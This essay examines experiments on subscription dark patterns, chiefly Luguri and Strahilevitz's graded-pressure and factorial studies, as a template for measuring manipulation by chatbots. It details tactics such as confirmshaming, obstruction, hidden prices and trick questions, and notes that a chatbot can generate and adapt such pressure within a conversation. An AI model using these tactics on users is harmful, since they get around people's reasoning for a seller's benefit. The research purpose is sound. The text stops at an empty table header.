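# Subscription sign-up and cancellation experiments on dark patterns as a template for measuring AI manipulation

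## Measuring manipulation by paid sign-ups

Since 2019, researchers in law and behavioural science have run experiments to measure how far the design of a web page can push people into buying a subscription. In a simple version, participants complete an online survey that pays a few dollars, then see a pop-up offering an online backup plan at $8 a month, with two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the second button instead reads "No thanks, I don't mind losing my photos". Everything else stays the same. The researchers then compare how many people accept in each half.

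Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, hired people in Britain to review the website of BeanStocks, a made-up investment service. When the reviewers had finished, a message told them that their answers had been submitted and invited them, as a thank-you, to open an offer to start investing with BeanStocks from £10. The message added that the offer was not part of the survey. This deception was useful because people who know they are in a persuasion experiment may resist, or play along to please the researchers. Zac and colleagues also counted anyone who closed the window after seeing the offer as having refused it. Excluding those people would have made the most irritating screens look more effective than they were, because the people they irritated most would not have been counted.

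### Dark patterns and four common tactics

The reworded button is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices that serve the designer and that they would probably not otherwise make. The user experience designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, according to *Dark commercial patterns* (OECD, 2022), a report for consumer regulators. Definitions differ on whether the designer must know the effect. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021), which started this line of work with an experiment on mild and aggressive pressure, refers to designers who "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. The OECD definition covers practices that subvert or impair the consumer's autonomy or choice, without mentioning the designer's knowledge. An experiment can test whether a dark pattern changes people's choices without settling this difference, by showing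 the same offer to other people without the trick.

The OECD sorts dark patterns, such as countdown timers and charges that appear only at checkout, into seven categories. Four tactics are common in subscriptions.

*Confirmshaming* means wording the refusal so that it sounds foolish or shameful. ISED's *Types of dark patterns*, a Canadian government consumer page, gives the example of a discount offer whose refusal button reads "No thanks, I like paying full price". Deceptive Design, Brignull's online catalogue, records a more extreme real case from 2018, in which a seller of first-aid kits asked for permission to send notifications and labelled the refusal "No, I prefer to bleed to death".

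*Obstruction* makes refusing or cancelling take more steps or time than accepting. Some authors call it a roach motel, after the insect trap that is easy to enter and hard to leave. It can occur at sign-up or at cancellation. A sign-up screen may offer only "Accept" and "More information", so a person who wants to refuse has to click further to find out how. A person who tries to cancel may see "Step 1 of 5: tell us why you're leaving". *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) cites Amazon Prime's multistep cancellation process, which the US Federal Trade Commission challenged in court, as a prominent example of obstruction at cancellation. A study of obstruction at sign-up does not measure obstruction at cancellation, even if both are called by the same name.

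*Preselection* means the seller's preferred option is already selected when the page opens. For example, a box labeled "Yes, add backup for $8 a month" is already ticked, and anyone who doesn't untick it buys the plan.

*Nagging* is repeating a request after the person has turned it down, as in "You still haven't added backup. Add it now?" Unlike a shaming button or a pre-ticked box, it can't be seen in a single screenshot, because it depends on a sequence of requests. *SusBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents that operate websites fall for dark patterns, therefore leaves out nagging, which has no definable interface structure to insert into a page.

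### Why there has to be a control group

Some people want a backup plan and would accept the offer on any screen. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people accept on the screen with the shaming button. We can't tell from that figure alone how many accepted because of the button, so the researchers need a control group that gets the same offer with a plain choice between yes and no. If 100 out of 1,000 accept there, the acceptance rate is 10 percent for the plain offer and 20 percent for the shaming screen, and the effect of the design is the difference of 10 percentage points.

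The inference depends on two precautions. First, a computer assigns people to groups at random, so keen and reluctant buyers are spread roughly evenly across the groups. Second, the groups' screens differ in only one respect. For example, Zac and colleagues showed their control group a green "Proceed to payment" button and a red "Reject" button. For one of the other groups, they kept the text of the offer and made the reject button pale grey. Random assignment can still produce unequal groups by chance. Zac and colleagues found that income was distributed differently in some of their groups, and they adjusted for it in part of their analysis.

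The gap describes only the group as a whole. In the invented example, the button contributed to about half of the 200 acceptances, but no one can tell which ones. The gap is also a net figure, because a rude button may win over some people and put off others who would have bought the plan. If it wins over 13 percent and puts off 3 percent, the experiment shows a gap of 10 percentage points and doesn't reveal that anyone was put off.

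What a comparison measures also depends on what the control group gets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments in which a chatbot argued for one side of a question, while the control group read information cards that also leaned to one side. The comparison shows what the chatbot adds to slanted material, but not how far it would move people compared with a neutral account.

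### Differences, ratios and odds

Researchers report the gap in more than one way, and the choice can make the same result look large or small. The difference in percentage points is one rate minus the other: from 10 to 20 percent is 10 points. The ratio is one rate divided by the other: acceptance has doubled. Some studies, including that of Akbulut and colleagues, use an odds ratio. The odds of accepting are the share who accept divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. With invented numbers:

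| Control group | Altered screen | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 1.5 |

A seller who shows the altered screen to 1,000 people gains 20 customers in the top row and 100 in each of the other two. The difference is the figure to use for measuring how many people a design affects. A ratio on its own can mislead, since a product that hardly anyone wants needs very few extra buyers to double its sales. The odds ratio is close to the plain ratio when acceptance is rare but diverges from it as acceptance becomes common, so a reader who takes an odds ratio of 2.25 to mean "2.25 times as many people" will overstate the effect.

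These figures also vary by chance. For rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual 95 percent margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂). With 1,000 people in each group, rates of 10 and 20 percent give a difference of 10 points, plus or minus about 3. With 100 in each group, the margin is almost 10 points, so the range nearly includes zero, which would mean the button had no effect.

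### Hypothetical choices, believed stakes and real stakes

A click on "Accept" is more informative when the person expects to pay. In a hypothetical-choice study, the researcher describes an offer, or shows a picture of one, and asks what participants would do. Such studies are cheap and deceive nobody, but participants can say yes without being charged, or claim they would have seen through the trick without being tested.

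The best-known subscription experiments use believed stakes, meaning that participants think they will be charged but nobody is. Luguri and Strahilevitz told participants that they had a subscription to an identity-theft protection service, free for six months and billed monthly after that, unless they declined it. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that participants believed their money was at stake, but that the researchers took no payments and explained the deception to everyone at the end. BeanStocks customers chose an amount on a payment page, but did not pay either, because the explanation appeared before they could enter their full card details.

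This measure depends on participants believing they would be billed. Luguri and Strahilevitz did not ask for a card number. They told participants that the website had worked out their postal address from their internet connection and zip code, and that the bills would go there. Zac and colleagues suspect that many participants did not feel they faced an actual cost, so they added the payment page. Their objection is fair, but the comparison between groups still has some value, because the control group heard the same story and disbelief should raise acceptance there too. Disbelief does weaken the inference that people who clicked "accept" would have paid.

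With real stakes, the choice changes the money or goods that participants receive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people pick an e-book, some with a chatbot's help, and then either keep it or take a dollar in cash. This removes the worry about whether participants believe the stakes are real, but the stakes are very small. Researchers could not easily raise them. Akbulut and colleagues point out that doing real harm to participants for the sake of an experiment is indefensible, and trapping people in a subscription they will go on paying for would be such a harm. Believed stakes avoid this problem but require deceiving participants.

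### Why a subscription interests people who study AI

Researchers want to know how much chatbots change what people do, but evidence on AI influence has been "almost entirely limited" to attitudes, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). A typical participant rates agreement with a statement, talks to a chatbot and rates it again. Participants give up nothing by changing their rating, and it is hard to know what a shift from 55 to 62 on a 100-point scale would lead anyone to do. The paper adds that in other fields, effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond.

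A paid sign-up is a better thing to count in several ways. It costs the person something. It either happens or it doesn't, so two research teams can compare their figures without arguing over scales. And the person can undo it later, which gives the researcher a second look at the same decision after the pressure has gone. Someone who cancels at the first quiet moment probably did not want the plan. (The reverse does not follow: people also stay subscribed through inertia, that is, through inaction although they would rather cancel.)

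AI researchers have begun to use similar measures. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions under their own names, and counted only those who went to a separate website and completed the form. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares a chatbot with professional fundraisers by how much real money people gave to charity. Akbulut and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a subscription. Participants could give up part or all of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement, from three days' supply for a fifth of the bonus to seven days' supply for all of it. The supplements were fictitious, but participants believed the stakes were real. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books the chatbot had been promoting, then let them choose again between the book and the dollar.

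### A fixed screen and a conversation

In the subscription experiments, everyone in a group saw the same screen, so a reader can look at a picture of it and know what the treatment was, and another team can copy it exactly.

Conventional dark patterns are typically fixed parts of an interface, whereas a chatbot can generate its own during a conversation and adapt them to the user and the preceding dialogue (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026, *AI Watchdog*). Researchers who study steering (an AI system's attempts, on instruction or by tendency, to move a user toward a particular choice) can therefore randomise the chatbot's instructions, but not the exact words that reach the participant. One person in the "shaming" group may get three guilt-laden messages and the next person none. Researchers have to measure the delivered pressure, meaning the steering that a participant actually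 met, from the transcripts afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to look for manipulative cues in the chatbot's replies, while Poonsiriwong and colleagues had human coders check whether the conversations contained the planned dark patterns.

The pressure a chatbot applies depends partly on the participant, so measuring it does not fully restore the control that a fixed screen gave. Someone who says yes at once gives the chatbot no reason to press, while someone who keeps refusing may receive one appeal after another. Researchers who compared people who met a lot of pressure with people who met little could therefore find that pressure went with refusal, even if every appeal had made acceptance more likely. Only the comparison between the randomly assigned groups avoids this bias.

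Extra acceptances are also hard to interpret. When a designer changes "Decline" to "No thanks, I don't mind losing my photos", the participant learns nothing new about the backup plan, so any rise in acceptance is not due to better reasons. A chatbot may shame the same person but also mention, truthfully, that the plan covers phones as well as laptops, and the person may buy it for that reason. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which gets around a person's capacity to reason, from rational persuasion, which supplies facts and leaves the person to weigh them. Because their count of changed choices may include the effects of both, they call it "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

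## Mild and aggressive pressure on the same offer

Luguri and Strahilevitz posted a draft of the first experiment of this kind in 2019 and published it in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021. They used graded pressure, a design in which each group gets the same offer with a different amount of steering. The offer was accepted by 11.3 percent of the control group, who could simply say no, 25.8 percent of the group under mild pressure, and 41.9 percent of the group under aggressive pressure. The last figure omits 65 people who quit partway through the aggressive screens. Including them lowers the estimated effect of aggressive pressure, and a screen-by-screen comparison lowers it further.

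### A privacy survey with an offer at the end

The survey company Dynata recruited a sample of American adults, weighted to match the census. The researchers kept 1,963 participants after removing people who failed an attention check, took less than 4 or more than 47.5 minutes, or said at the end that they had not taken the survey seriously at all.

Most of the survey really was about privacy. Participants gave their age, income and other details. These included their zip code and telephone number, which later made it more believable that the website knew where they lived. They then filled in a short personality questionnaire and answered questions about what companies may do with customers' data, such as how long they may keep it and whether they may pass it on.

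Participants then saw a page with the words "Calculating your privacy propensity score", although nothing was being calculated. After a short delay, every participant read that their answers showed a heightened concern about privacy, and that the researchers had therefore signed them up for a data protection and credit monitoring plan run by a corporate partner. The plan was free for six months, then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month, and subscribers could cancel at any time. The price was assigned at random and made no detectable difference to acceptance.

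Because enrolment was automatic, even the control group had to act to leave the plan. Luguri and Strahilevitz therefore think 11.3 percent overstates real demand. People are reluctant to give up something they believe they already have, and a bill six months away is easy to discount. Both effects apply equally to all three groups.

### From one answer to seven

The control group read a description of the plan, with the benefit and the cost in bold, above the options "Accept" and "Decline". Either answer ended the offer. Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* reproduces the control page and the mild version.

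The mild group read the same description, but their options were "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was already selected, and "Other options". This design combined preselection with obstruction, since nobody could refuse on that page. The word "recommended" may also have had an effect, because readers could not tell who was recommending the plan or why.

People who chose "Other options" came to a second page. To refuse, they had to select "I do not want to protect my data or credit history", a clear case of confirmshaming. The other choice was a longer sentence accepting the plan. Those who refused again reached a third page, which asked why they had turned down this valuable protection. Some of the listed reasons were embarrassing, such as that their credit rating was already bad or that they did not believe identity theft could happen to them. People could also say that they already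 paid for a similar service, type their own reason, or change their minds and sign up.

The aggressive group started with the same first two pages. Anyone who refused on both then had to read three pages about identity theft: what it is, what a thief can do with personal information, and how common it is. Nobody could move on from a page until a ten-second countdown ended. The only options were to accept the plan or to choose "I would like to read more information", so a person who wanted to refuse had to keep asking for more information.

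After the third page, people saw a trick question. It warned that they could become victims of identity theft and asked, "Are you sure you want to decline this free identity theft protection?" The answers were "No, cancel" and "Yes". "No, cancel" accepted the plan, though someone in a hurry might well click it to decline. People who declined by choosing "Yes" still had to get through the page of reasons that ended the mild version.

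Refusing took one answer in the control group and three in the mild group. In the aggressive group it took seven answers and at least 30 seconds of waiting. Accepting took one answer in every group.

### What "228 percent" means

Luguri and Strahilevitz report that acceptance increased over the control group by 228 percent under mild pressure and 371 percent under aggressive pressure. These percentages are the ratios of each group's acceptance rate to the control rate (25.8 / 11.3 = 2.28 and 41.9 / 11.3 = 3.71), so the actual increases were 128 percent and 271 percent. The University of Chicago Law School says people under aggressive pressure were "more than four times" as likely to subscribe, which overstates the published ratio of 3.71.

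Mild pressure raised the acceptance rate by 14.5 percentage points and aggressive pressure by 30.6, with margins of error of about 4 and 5 points. Neither result is plausibly due to chance. The authors call the effects enormous by the standards of social science and compare them with findings from shops, where moving toothbrushes to eye level raised sales by 8 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the relative strength of the dark patterns, because the toothbrush buyers paid at the till, while the participants accepted an offer that would cost them nothing for six months.

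The 2019 draft of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* proposed that courts should presume a design unlawful if it more than doubles acceptance. When a rate more than doubles, over half of the people who accepted would, on average, have refused the plain offer. For the mild screens, the share is (25.8 − 11.3) / 25.8, or 56 percent. The draft also acknowledged a weakness in this rule. If 40 percent of people want a product anyway and a manipulative screen brings in another 20 percent, acceptance rises by only half and the rule does not apply, although the screen has swayed a larger share of people than the mild screens did in the experiment.

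### The people who left

Participants could close the survey at any time but lost their payment if they did. Nine people left during the mild screens and 65 during the aggressive ones. The researchers left them out of the acceptance rates, so the 41.9 percent is 217 acceptances among the 518 people who stayed to the end of the offer.

Zac and colleagues counted anyone who closed the BeanStocks offer as refusing it, because leaving out the people who quit makes the more irritating screens look more effective than they are. In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) found that drop-out in online experiments is common and often differs between groups, which undermines random assignment.

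*A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) describes a way to put limits on the error caused by people leaving a study. Researchers calculate the result under the most extreme assumptions about the people who left, which here are that all of them would have refused and that all of them would have accepted. The true figure has to lie between the two results.

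| Group | Accepted, of those who stayed | Left | Rate if all leavers refused | Rate if all leavers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 73 of 644 (11.3%) | none recorded | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Mild | 155 of 600 (25.8%) | 9 | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| Aggressive | 217 of 518 (41.9%) | 65 | 37.2% | 48.4% |

The aggressive version has the higher acceptance rate whatever the people who left would have done. If everyone who left the mild group would have accepted and everyone who left the aggressive group would have refused, the gap is 10.3 percentage points. Under the opposite assumption, it is 22.9 points.

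The 37.2 percent figure is the better measure of how many people accepted the offer. Anyone who wanted the plan, or just wanted the questions to stop, could accept with one click and still collect the survey payment. The people who left gave up that payment, usually after at least ten minutes of work, so they probably didn't want the plan. Strahilevitz gave both the raw and adjusted rates in a presentation to California's privacy regulator.

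The lower figure is better for counting how many people agreed, but the upper figure is better for estimating how many would have received a bill. According to the cover story, everyone was already enrolled, and closing the browser did not guarantee a way out. A real company that billed everyone who had not completed the refusal would have billed 282 of the 583 people in the aggressive group, or 48.4 percent.

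### Where people gave in

The researchers also recorded the page on which each person accepted:

| Page | Mild (609 people) | Aggressive (583 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options" | 117 | 141 |
| Confirmshaming choice | 35 | 22 |
| Three information pages | not used | 29 |
| Trick question | not used | 24 |
| Reasons for refusing | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 155 | 217 |

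Most acceptances came on the first page, before anyone saw a shaming sentence or a countdown. Across both groups, 258 of 1,192 people (21.6 percent) accepted there, compared with 11.3 percent in the control group. Replacing "Decline" with "Other options", preselecting the accept option and labeling it "recommended" nearly doubled acceptance. The information pages accounted for fewer acceptances. The paper's 2019 draft attributes 19 percent of acceptances in the aggressive group to them, but the counts in its appendix give 13 percent.

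The first page also serves as a check on the experiment, because it was identical in both groups and participants couldn't know what would follow. The acceptance rates on that page should therefore have been about the same, but they were 19.2 percent in the mild group and 24.2 percent in the aggressive group. The margin of error on that 5-point gap is 4.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 27. The gap may well be due to chance. Removing unserious participants may also have made the groups slightly different. The question about seriousness came after the offer, and people irritated by the aggressive screens may have been more likely to say that they had not taken the survey seriously. Those people would mostly have refused on the first page, so removing them would raise the first-page acceptance rate in the aggressive group. We can't tell from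 the published counts which explanation is right.

The extra aggressive screens did not cause the gap on the first page, so an estimate of their effect should leave it out. After both shared pages, 25.0 percent of the mild group and 28.0 percent of the aggressive group had accepted, a difference of 3 points. Another 9.3 percent of the aggressive group accepted later, compared with 0.5 percent of the mild group. The extra screens therefore added about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

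That is much less than the 16-point gap between the published rates of 25.8 and 41.9 percent. Of those 16 points, about 4 come from leaving out the people who quit, and 3 had already appeared while the two versions were still identical. The remaining 9 come from the information pages and the trick question. By comparison, the two shared pages raised acceptance by about 15 points over the control group.

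Acceptance counts can understate the strength of the later tactics, because the people who were easiest to persuade had already accepted and left by the time the information pages appeared. Luguri and Strahilevitz make this point and warn against ranking the tactics by these counts. The trick question brought in only 24 people, but at most 391 people saw it, all of whom had already refused repeatedly, so at least 6 percent of them accepted. About the same share accepted on the confirmshaming page (57 of the 934 who reached it), and those people had refused only once.

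Because the two versions share their opening pages, the experiment is still a fair test of the extra screens' combined effect. A computer randomly assigned people to the versions, and 457 in the mild group and at most 420 in the aggressive group refused the offer on both shared pages. Three of the 457 later accepted, compared with 54 of the 420. The extra screens therefore led some people who had refused twice to accept, or at least to click yes.

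### Annoyance and lost goodwill

A company that annoys its customers may lose more than it gains, so the researchers looked for signs of a backlash. Before revealing the deception, they asked participants what mood they were in, how free they had felt to refuse, and whether they would take part in another study by the same team. They also counted how many participants left angry comments.

| Measure | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
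|---|---|---|---|
| Mood (1 = happy and relaxed, 7 = aggravated and annoyed) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Wrote an angry comment | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = completely free) | 6.21 | 5.81 | 4.74 |
| Interest in a follow-up study (7 = extremely interested) | 4.46 | 4.11 | 3.97 |

The aggressive screens put people in a worse mood and doubled the share of angry comments. The mild group did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure. This is why Luguri and Strahilevitz call mild dark patterns the "most insidious". A seller who uses them gains customers and hears few complaints, so they have little reason to stop. Luguri and Strahilevitz add that less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version, but it is debatable how firmly the data support this.

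Their argument is about the balance of gains and losses, though readers sometimes take it to be about effectiveness. The aggressive screens were more effective at getting people to accept, but a 2022 review by Hila Keren in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, reports that the subtler manipulations were the most effective. Out of every 1,000 people, the mild screens would get about 255 to accept and drive away 15, while the aggressive screens would get 372 to accept and drive away 111. Whether the extra 117 acceptances are worth 96 more people leaving depends on the business. A company that relies on repeat customers would probably choose the mild version, but one that doesn't expect its customers to return might not.

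The evidence that mild pressure does a seller no harm is also weaker than it looks from the mood scores. People in the mild group felt less free to refuse than the control group. They were also less interested in a follow-up study, and their interest was statistically no different from the aggressive group's. Perhaps the mild screens left people slightly reluctant to deal with the researchers again, but not angry enough to say so. All of this was measured within minutes of the offer. A customer who clicked through the mild screens without much thought would be more likely to get angry six months later, when the first bill came.

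People who accepted were in much the same mood in all three groups, while people who refused under aggressive pressure were clearly more annoyed than other refusers. The paper concludes that dark patterns cause no emotional backlash when they succeed. But three quarters of those who accepted in the aggressive group did so on the first two pages, which were the same as in the mild version, so they never saw a countdown or the trick question. Their mood is weak evidence of how people feel when they give in after six screens of pressure, and the 54 people who accepted later are too few to show up clearly in the average. The aggressive group's mood scores probably also understate the annoyance, because people annoyed enough to leave never answered the question.

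### What three levels of pressure can establish

Random assignment makes the main result reliable. More people accepted the same offer when it was harder to refuse, and still more accepted when the researchers added further obstacles. This holds under any assumption about the people who left. The mild version more than doubled acceptance while hardly changing people's mood. An experiment with only a control group and the aggressive version would have missed this. It would have suggested that manipulation works but makes people angry, and a regulator might have concluded that the market would correct it.

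The three levels do not form a numerical scale, however. The paper refers to "different dosages" of dark patterns, but pressure has no unit like the milligram, so we cannot say that the aggressive version contained twice as much as the mild one. The published rates of 11, 26 and 42 percent look like a straight line, as if each step up in pressure added about 15 points. But a shorter information section or a second trick question would have changed the rate for the aggressive version. The results also do not show what an even more aggressive version would do. At some point, more people might leave than give in.

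The levels also differ in kind. The mild version combines preselection, obstruction and confirmshaming, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The aggressive version adds a question that people could misread, and some of its 24 acceptances may have come from participants who thought they were refusing. It also adds facts about how common identity theft is. Someone who accepts after reading them may have given in to the pressure of the countdown, or may have learned something and changed their mind for a good reason. The same doubt arises when a chatbot mixes guilt with useful information, and using a fixed screen does not remove it.

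Better control groups could separate some of these causes. Researchers could show one group the three information pages with a plain "Decline" button on each, to measure the effect of the information without the obstruction. Another group could click through seven politely worded pages, to measure the effect of length alone. To find out which tactic was responsible, researchers would have to test the tactics separately, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did in a second experiment. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, later tested nagging in its own version of a mock video-streaming site, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

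The fixed order of the pages is harder to work around. Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that many people gave in on the first page because they had met dark patterns elsewhere and expected a long struggle. If so, part of the apparent effect of a "recommended" label comes from obstruction they expected on later pages. They point out that testing this would require showing the tactics in random order. Even then, participants would bring expectations from years of other companies' pop-ups to the first page, whichever tactic it used.

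## Testing one tactic at a time

Because the first experiment bundled its tactics together, Luguri and Strahilevitz ran another in 2020 to measure the effects of individual tactics. They analysed the choices of 3,777 American adults, who were again offered a data protection plan, but this time each person saw a random combination of tactics. Hiding the price and wording the question confusingly each raised acceptance by about 15 percentage points. Obstruction added about 7 points and confirmshaming about 5. The "recommended" label made no detectable difference.

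### How a factorial experiment works

In a factorial experiment, researchers vary several features of the offer, called factors. For each factor, a computer picks one version at random for each participant. Suppose there are two factors. Half of the participants get a shaming refusal and half a neutral one. Separately, half have to click through an extra page before they can refuse. With invented acceptance rates:

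| | Can refuse at once | Extra page before refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 10% | 17% |
| Shaming wording | 15% | 22% |

An experiment that tested the two tactics only together would compare the 10 percent with the 22 percent. It would find a 12-point effect but couldn't show how much each tactic contributed. The other two groups show that shaming adds 5 points with or without the extra page, and that the extra page adds 7 points with either wording.

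Each participant also contributes to both comparisons. To measure the effect of shaming, the researchers compare everyone in the bottom row with everyone in the top row. Half of the people in each row saw the extra page, so the page can't explain the difference between the rows.

Luguri and Strahilevitz paired each of five wordings with each of four ways of answering, for 20 combinations. If the groups were about equal, roughly 755 people saw each wording and 944 saw each way of answering. Testing the same seven tactics in separate groups of 755, plus a control group of the same size, would have taken about 6,000 people.

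The drawback is that only about 189 people saw each combination of tactics, which matters if one tactic makes another stronger. Suppose the bottom-right figure in the invented table were 35 percent. Shaming would then add 5 points for people who could refuse at once and 18 for people who had to click through the extra page, so the average of 11.5 would be wrong for both groups. With 189 people per combination, the gap between those two effects would have to reach about 11 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The 2020 experiment therefore measures the average effect of each tactic well, but it is poor at showing how pairs of tactics work together.

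### The effect of each tactic

One of the five wordings was neutral. Another used confirmshaming. A third used scarcity, which means suggesting that an offer will soon run out, and a fourth used social proof, which means telling people that many others have accepted. The last made the price easy to overlook. The four ways of answering were a plain choice, a "recommended" label on the accept option, preselection, and obstruction. (The researchers also varied the monthly price and asked about plans to cancel.)

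| | Acceptance rate | Effect in percentage points | Margin of error, assuming equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | | | |
| Neutral | 14.8% | | |
| Scarcity | 14.3% | −0.5 | ±3.6 |
| Confirmshaming | 19.6% | +4.8 | ±3.8 |
| Social proof | 22.1% | +7.3 | ±3.9 |
| Hidden price | 30.1% | +15.3 | ±4.1 |
| **Way of answering** | | | |
| Plain choice | 16.7% | | |
| "Recommended" | 18.1% | +1.4 | ±3.4 |
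| Preselection | 20.1% | +3.4 | ±3.5 |
| Obstruction | 23.6% | +6.9 | ±3.6 |

Hiding the price had the largest effect in the table. On average, about half of the people who accepted when the price was hidden would have refused if it had been easy to see. This tactic differs from shaming or obstruction because people who overlook the price don't know what they are agreeing to.

Scarcity had no detectable effect. This may be due more to the product than to the tactic, since a data protection plan would not obviously run out. The result might be different for a hotel room or a concert ticket.

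The order in the table is reliable only where the gaps are large. Obstruction clearly beat the "recommended" label, but its 3.5-point lead over preselection is within the margin of error, as is social proof's lead over confirmshaming. Each figure also comes from one example of its tactic. The 5 points for confirmshaming, for instance, are the effect of one sentence on one offer. A crueller sentence might shame more people into accepting, and a longer detour might wear more people down.

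Neither baseline is the acceptance rate for a completely plain offer. The 14.8 percent for neutral wording includes people who faced obstruction or a preselected answer, because every wording appeared with every way of answering. We can estimate the rate for a plain offer if we assume that the effects simply add up. People with a plain choice accepted about 3 points less often than the average across the four ways of answering, and subtracting that from 14.8 gives about 12 percent. The control group in the first experiment accepted at 11.3 percent, so the two experiments seem to have started from similar levels of demand.

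### Taking the bundle apart

These figures can help explain the first experiment. Its opening page combined a "recommended" label, preselection and obstruction, and raised acceptance by 10.3 points over the control group. In the 2020 experiment, those tactics separately raised acceptance by 1.4, 3.4 and 6.9 points, a total of 11.7. Adding 4.8 points for confirmshaming brings the total to 16.5. The first two pages of the earlier experiment, which used all four tactics, raised acceptance by about 15 points.

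The match is close and suggests that the missing "Decline" button had a larger effect than the label or the preselected answer, but it is weak evidence that the tactics' effects simply add up. The margin of error on the total of 16.5 is about 9 points, because it combines the uncertainty in four separate estimates. The label, preselection and obstruction were also alternatives in the 2020 experiment, so no participant saw two of them together. The tactics could strengthen or weaken one another's effects by several points, and the totals would still look compatible.

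Confirmshaming appears similarly strong in both experiments. In the first, about 6 percent of the people who reached the shaming page accepted there. That page had no control group, so some of them might also have accepted a politely worded second offer. The 2020 experiment gives the better estimate, a difference of 4.8 points, because it compared confirmshaming with neutral wording.

### Cookie banners as a check on the ranking

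Obstruction also had a larger effect than visual tricks in a much larger set of everyday decisions. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask whether a website may track its visitors. They paid Americans to install a browser extension that showed its own banners and randomized the design for each person and website. Participants first visited a list of assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension carried out their choices wherever it technically could, so clicking "reject" had real consequences.

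On a neutral banner, which showed buttons for accepting, rejecting and changing the settings, people accepted all cookies 65 percent of the time on the assigned sites and 61 percent of the time in ordinary browsing. Farronato and colleagues then tried three kinds of manipulation:

| Change to the banner | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| "Reject" button moved behind the settings button | Rejection fell by 17.8% on assigned sites and 9.4% in ordinary browsing |
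| "Accept" button placed first | Acceptance rose by up to 3.8% |
| Other buttons greyed out | Acceptance rose by less than 2% |

The paper gives these effects as percentages, but they are probably percentage points. In ordinary browsing, closing the banner was the second most common response after accepting, so rejections must have made up less than about 20 percent of responses. A 9.4 percent cut in a rate that low would be less than 2 points, which is too small to be the strongest effect in the experiment. If the figures are percentage points, hiding the button prevented about half or more of all rejections.

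This took very little obstruction. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner, and having to open the settings added about 4 seconds. When some banners hid the "accept" button instead, people also shifted towards the options that were still easy to reach, so the effect doesn't depend on whether a company dislikes the hidden choice.

The experiment is better evidence for how the tactics rank than for how large their effects are. Accepting cookies costs no money, and most people accepted them on a neutral banner, while only about one person in eight wanted the data protection plan. Someone who would accept tracking to save 4 seconds might spend much longer avoiding a monthly bill. Moving a button behind a settings page also differs from the obstruction in the subscription experiment. In both studies, though, adding a step had a larger effect than changing how a button looked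 or was labelled.

Smaller studies may be unable to detect such effects. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, tested defaults, visual manipulation and obstruction on 228 people and found that most agreed to every request whatever the design. When nearly everyone already agrees, a tactic can change few people's decisions. The result is a good reason not to assume the ranking holds generally, but it is weak evidence that obstruction doesn't work on people who would otherwise refuse.

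Farronato and colleagues left out persuasive wording because there are so many ways to phrase a request that testing them would have required more groups than they had participants for. A factorial experiment uses participants efficiently, but it doesn't solve this problem, because every new sentence is another version to test.

### People who accepted without knowing it

Half of the participants in the 2020 experiment also had to answer a confirmation question containing a double negative, such as (to invent an example) "Would you prefer not to refuse this plan?" With the trick question, 33.4 percent of people accepted, compared with 19.2 percent without it. The figures for the separate tactics can't include this effect, because they average about 20 percent and would average about 26 percent if they did.

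The 14.2-point increase means that the question converted about 18 percent of the people who would otherwise have refused. The trick question in the first experiment converted at least 6 percent, but it was worded differently, and only people who had already refused several times saw it. The 2020 result supports Luguri and Strahilevitz's warning against ranking the earlier tactics by how many people accepted at each one.

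The researchers later asked people whether they had accepted. Only 16.7 percent of the trick-question group said they had, half the share who actually had. So at least half of the people who accepted didn't report it, and more than half if some of those who said they had accepted had in fact refused.

The simplest explanation is that these people misread the question and thought they were refusing. They might also have understood it and then forgotten, or been embarrassed to admit that they had given in. Forgetting is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since the survey took only minutes. The 16.7 percent is slightly below the 19.2 percent who accepted without the trick question. The trick question therefore produced many more acceptances but apparently no more people who believed they had accepted, as we would expect if nearly all of the extra acceptances were mistakes.

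An experiment needs both measurements, because either one alone would give the wrong answer. With only the recorded choices, the researchers would have seen a rise of 14 points and might have concluded that the question was very persuasive. With only the remembered choices, they would have concluded that it did nothing, although a company would have billed a third of the group. The best approach is to link the two answers for each person:

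| | Says they accepted | Says they refused |
|---|---|---|
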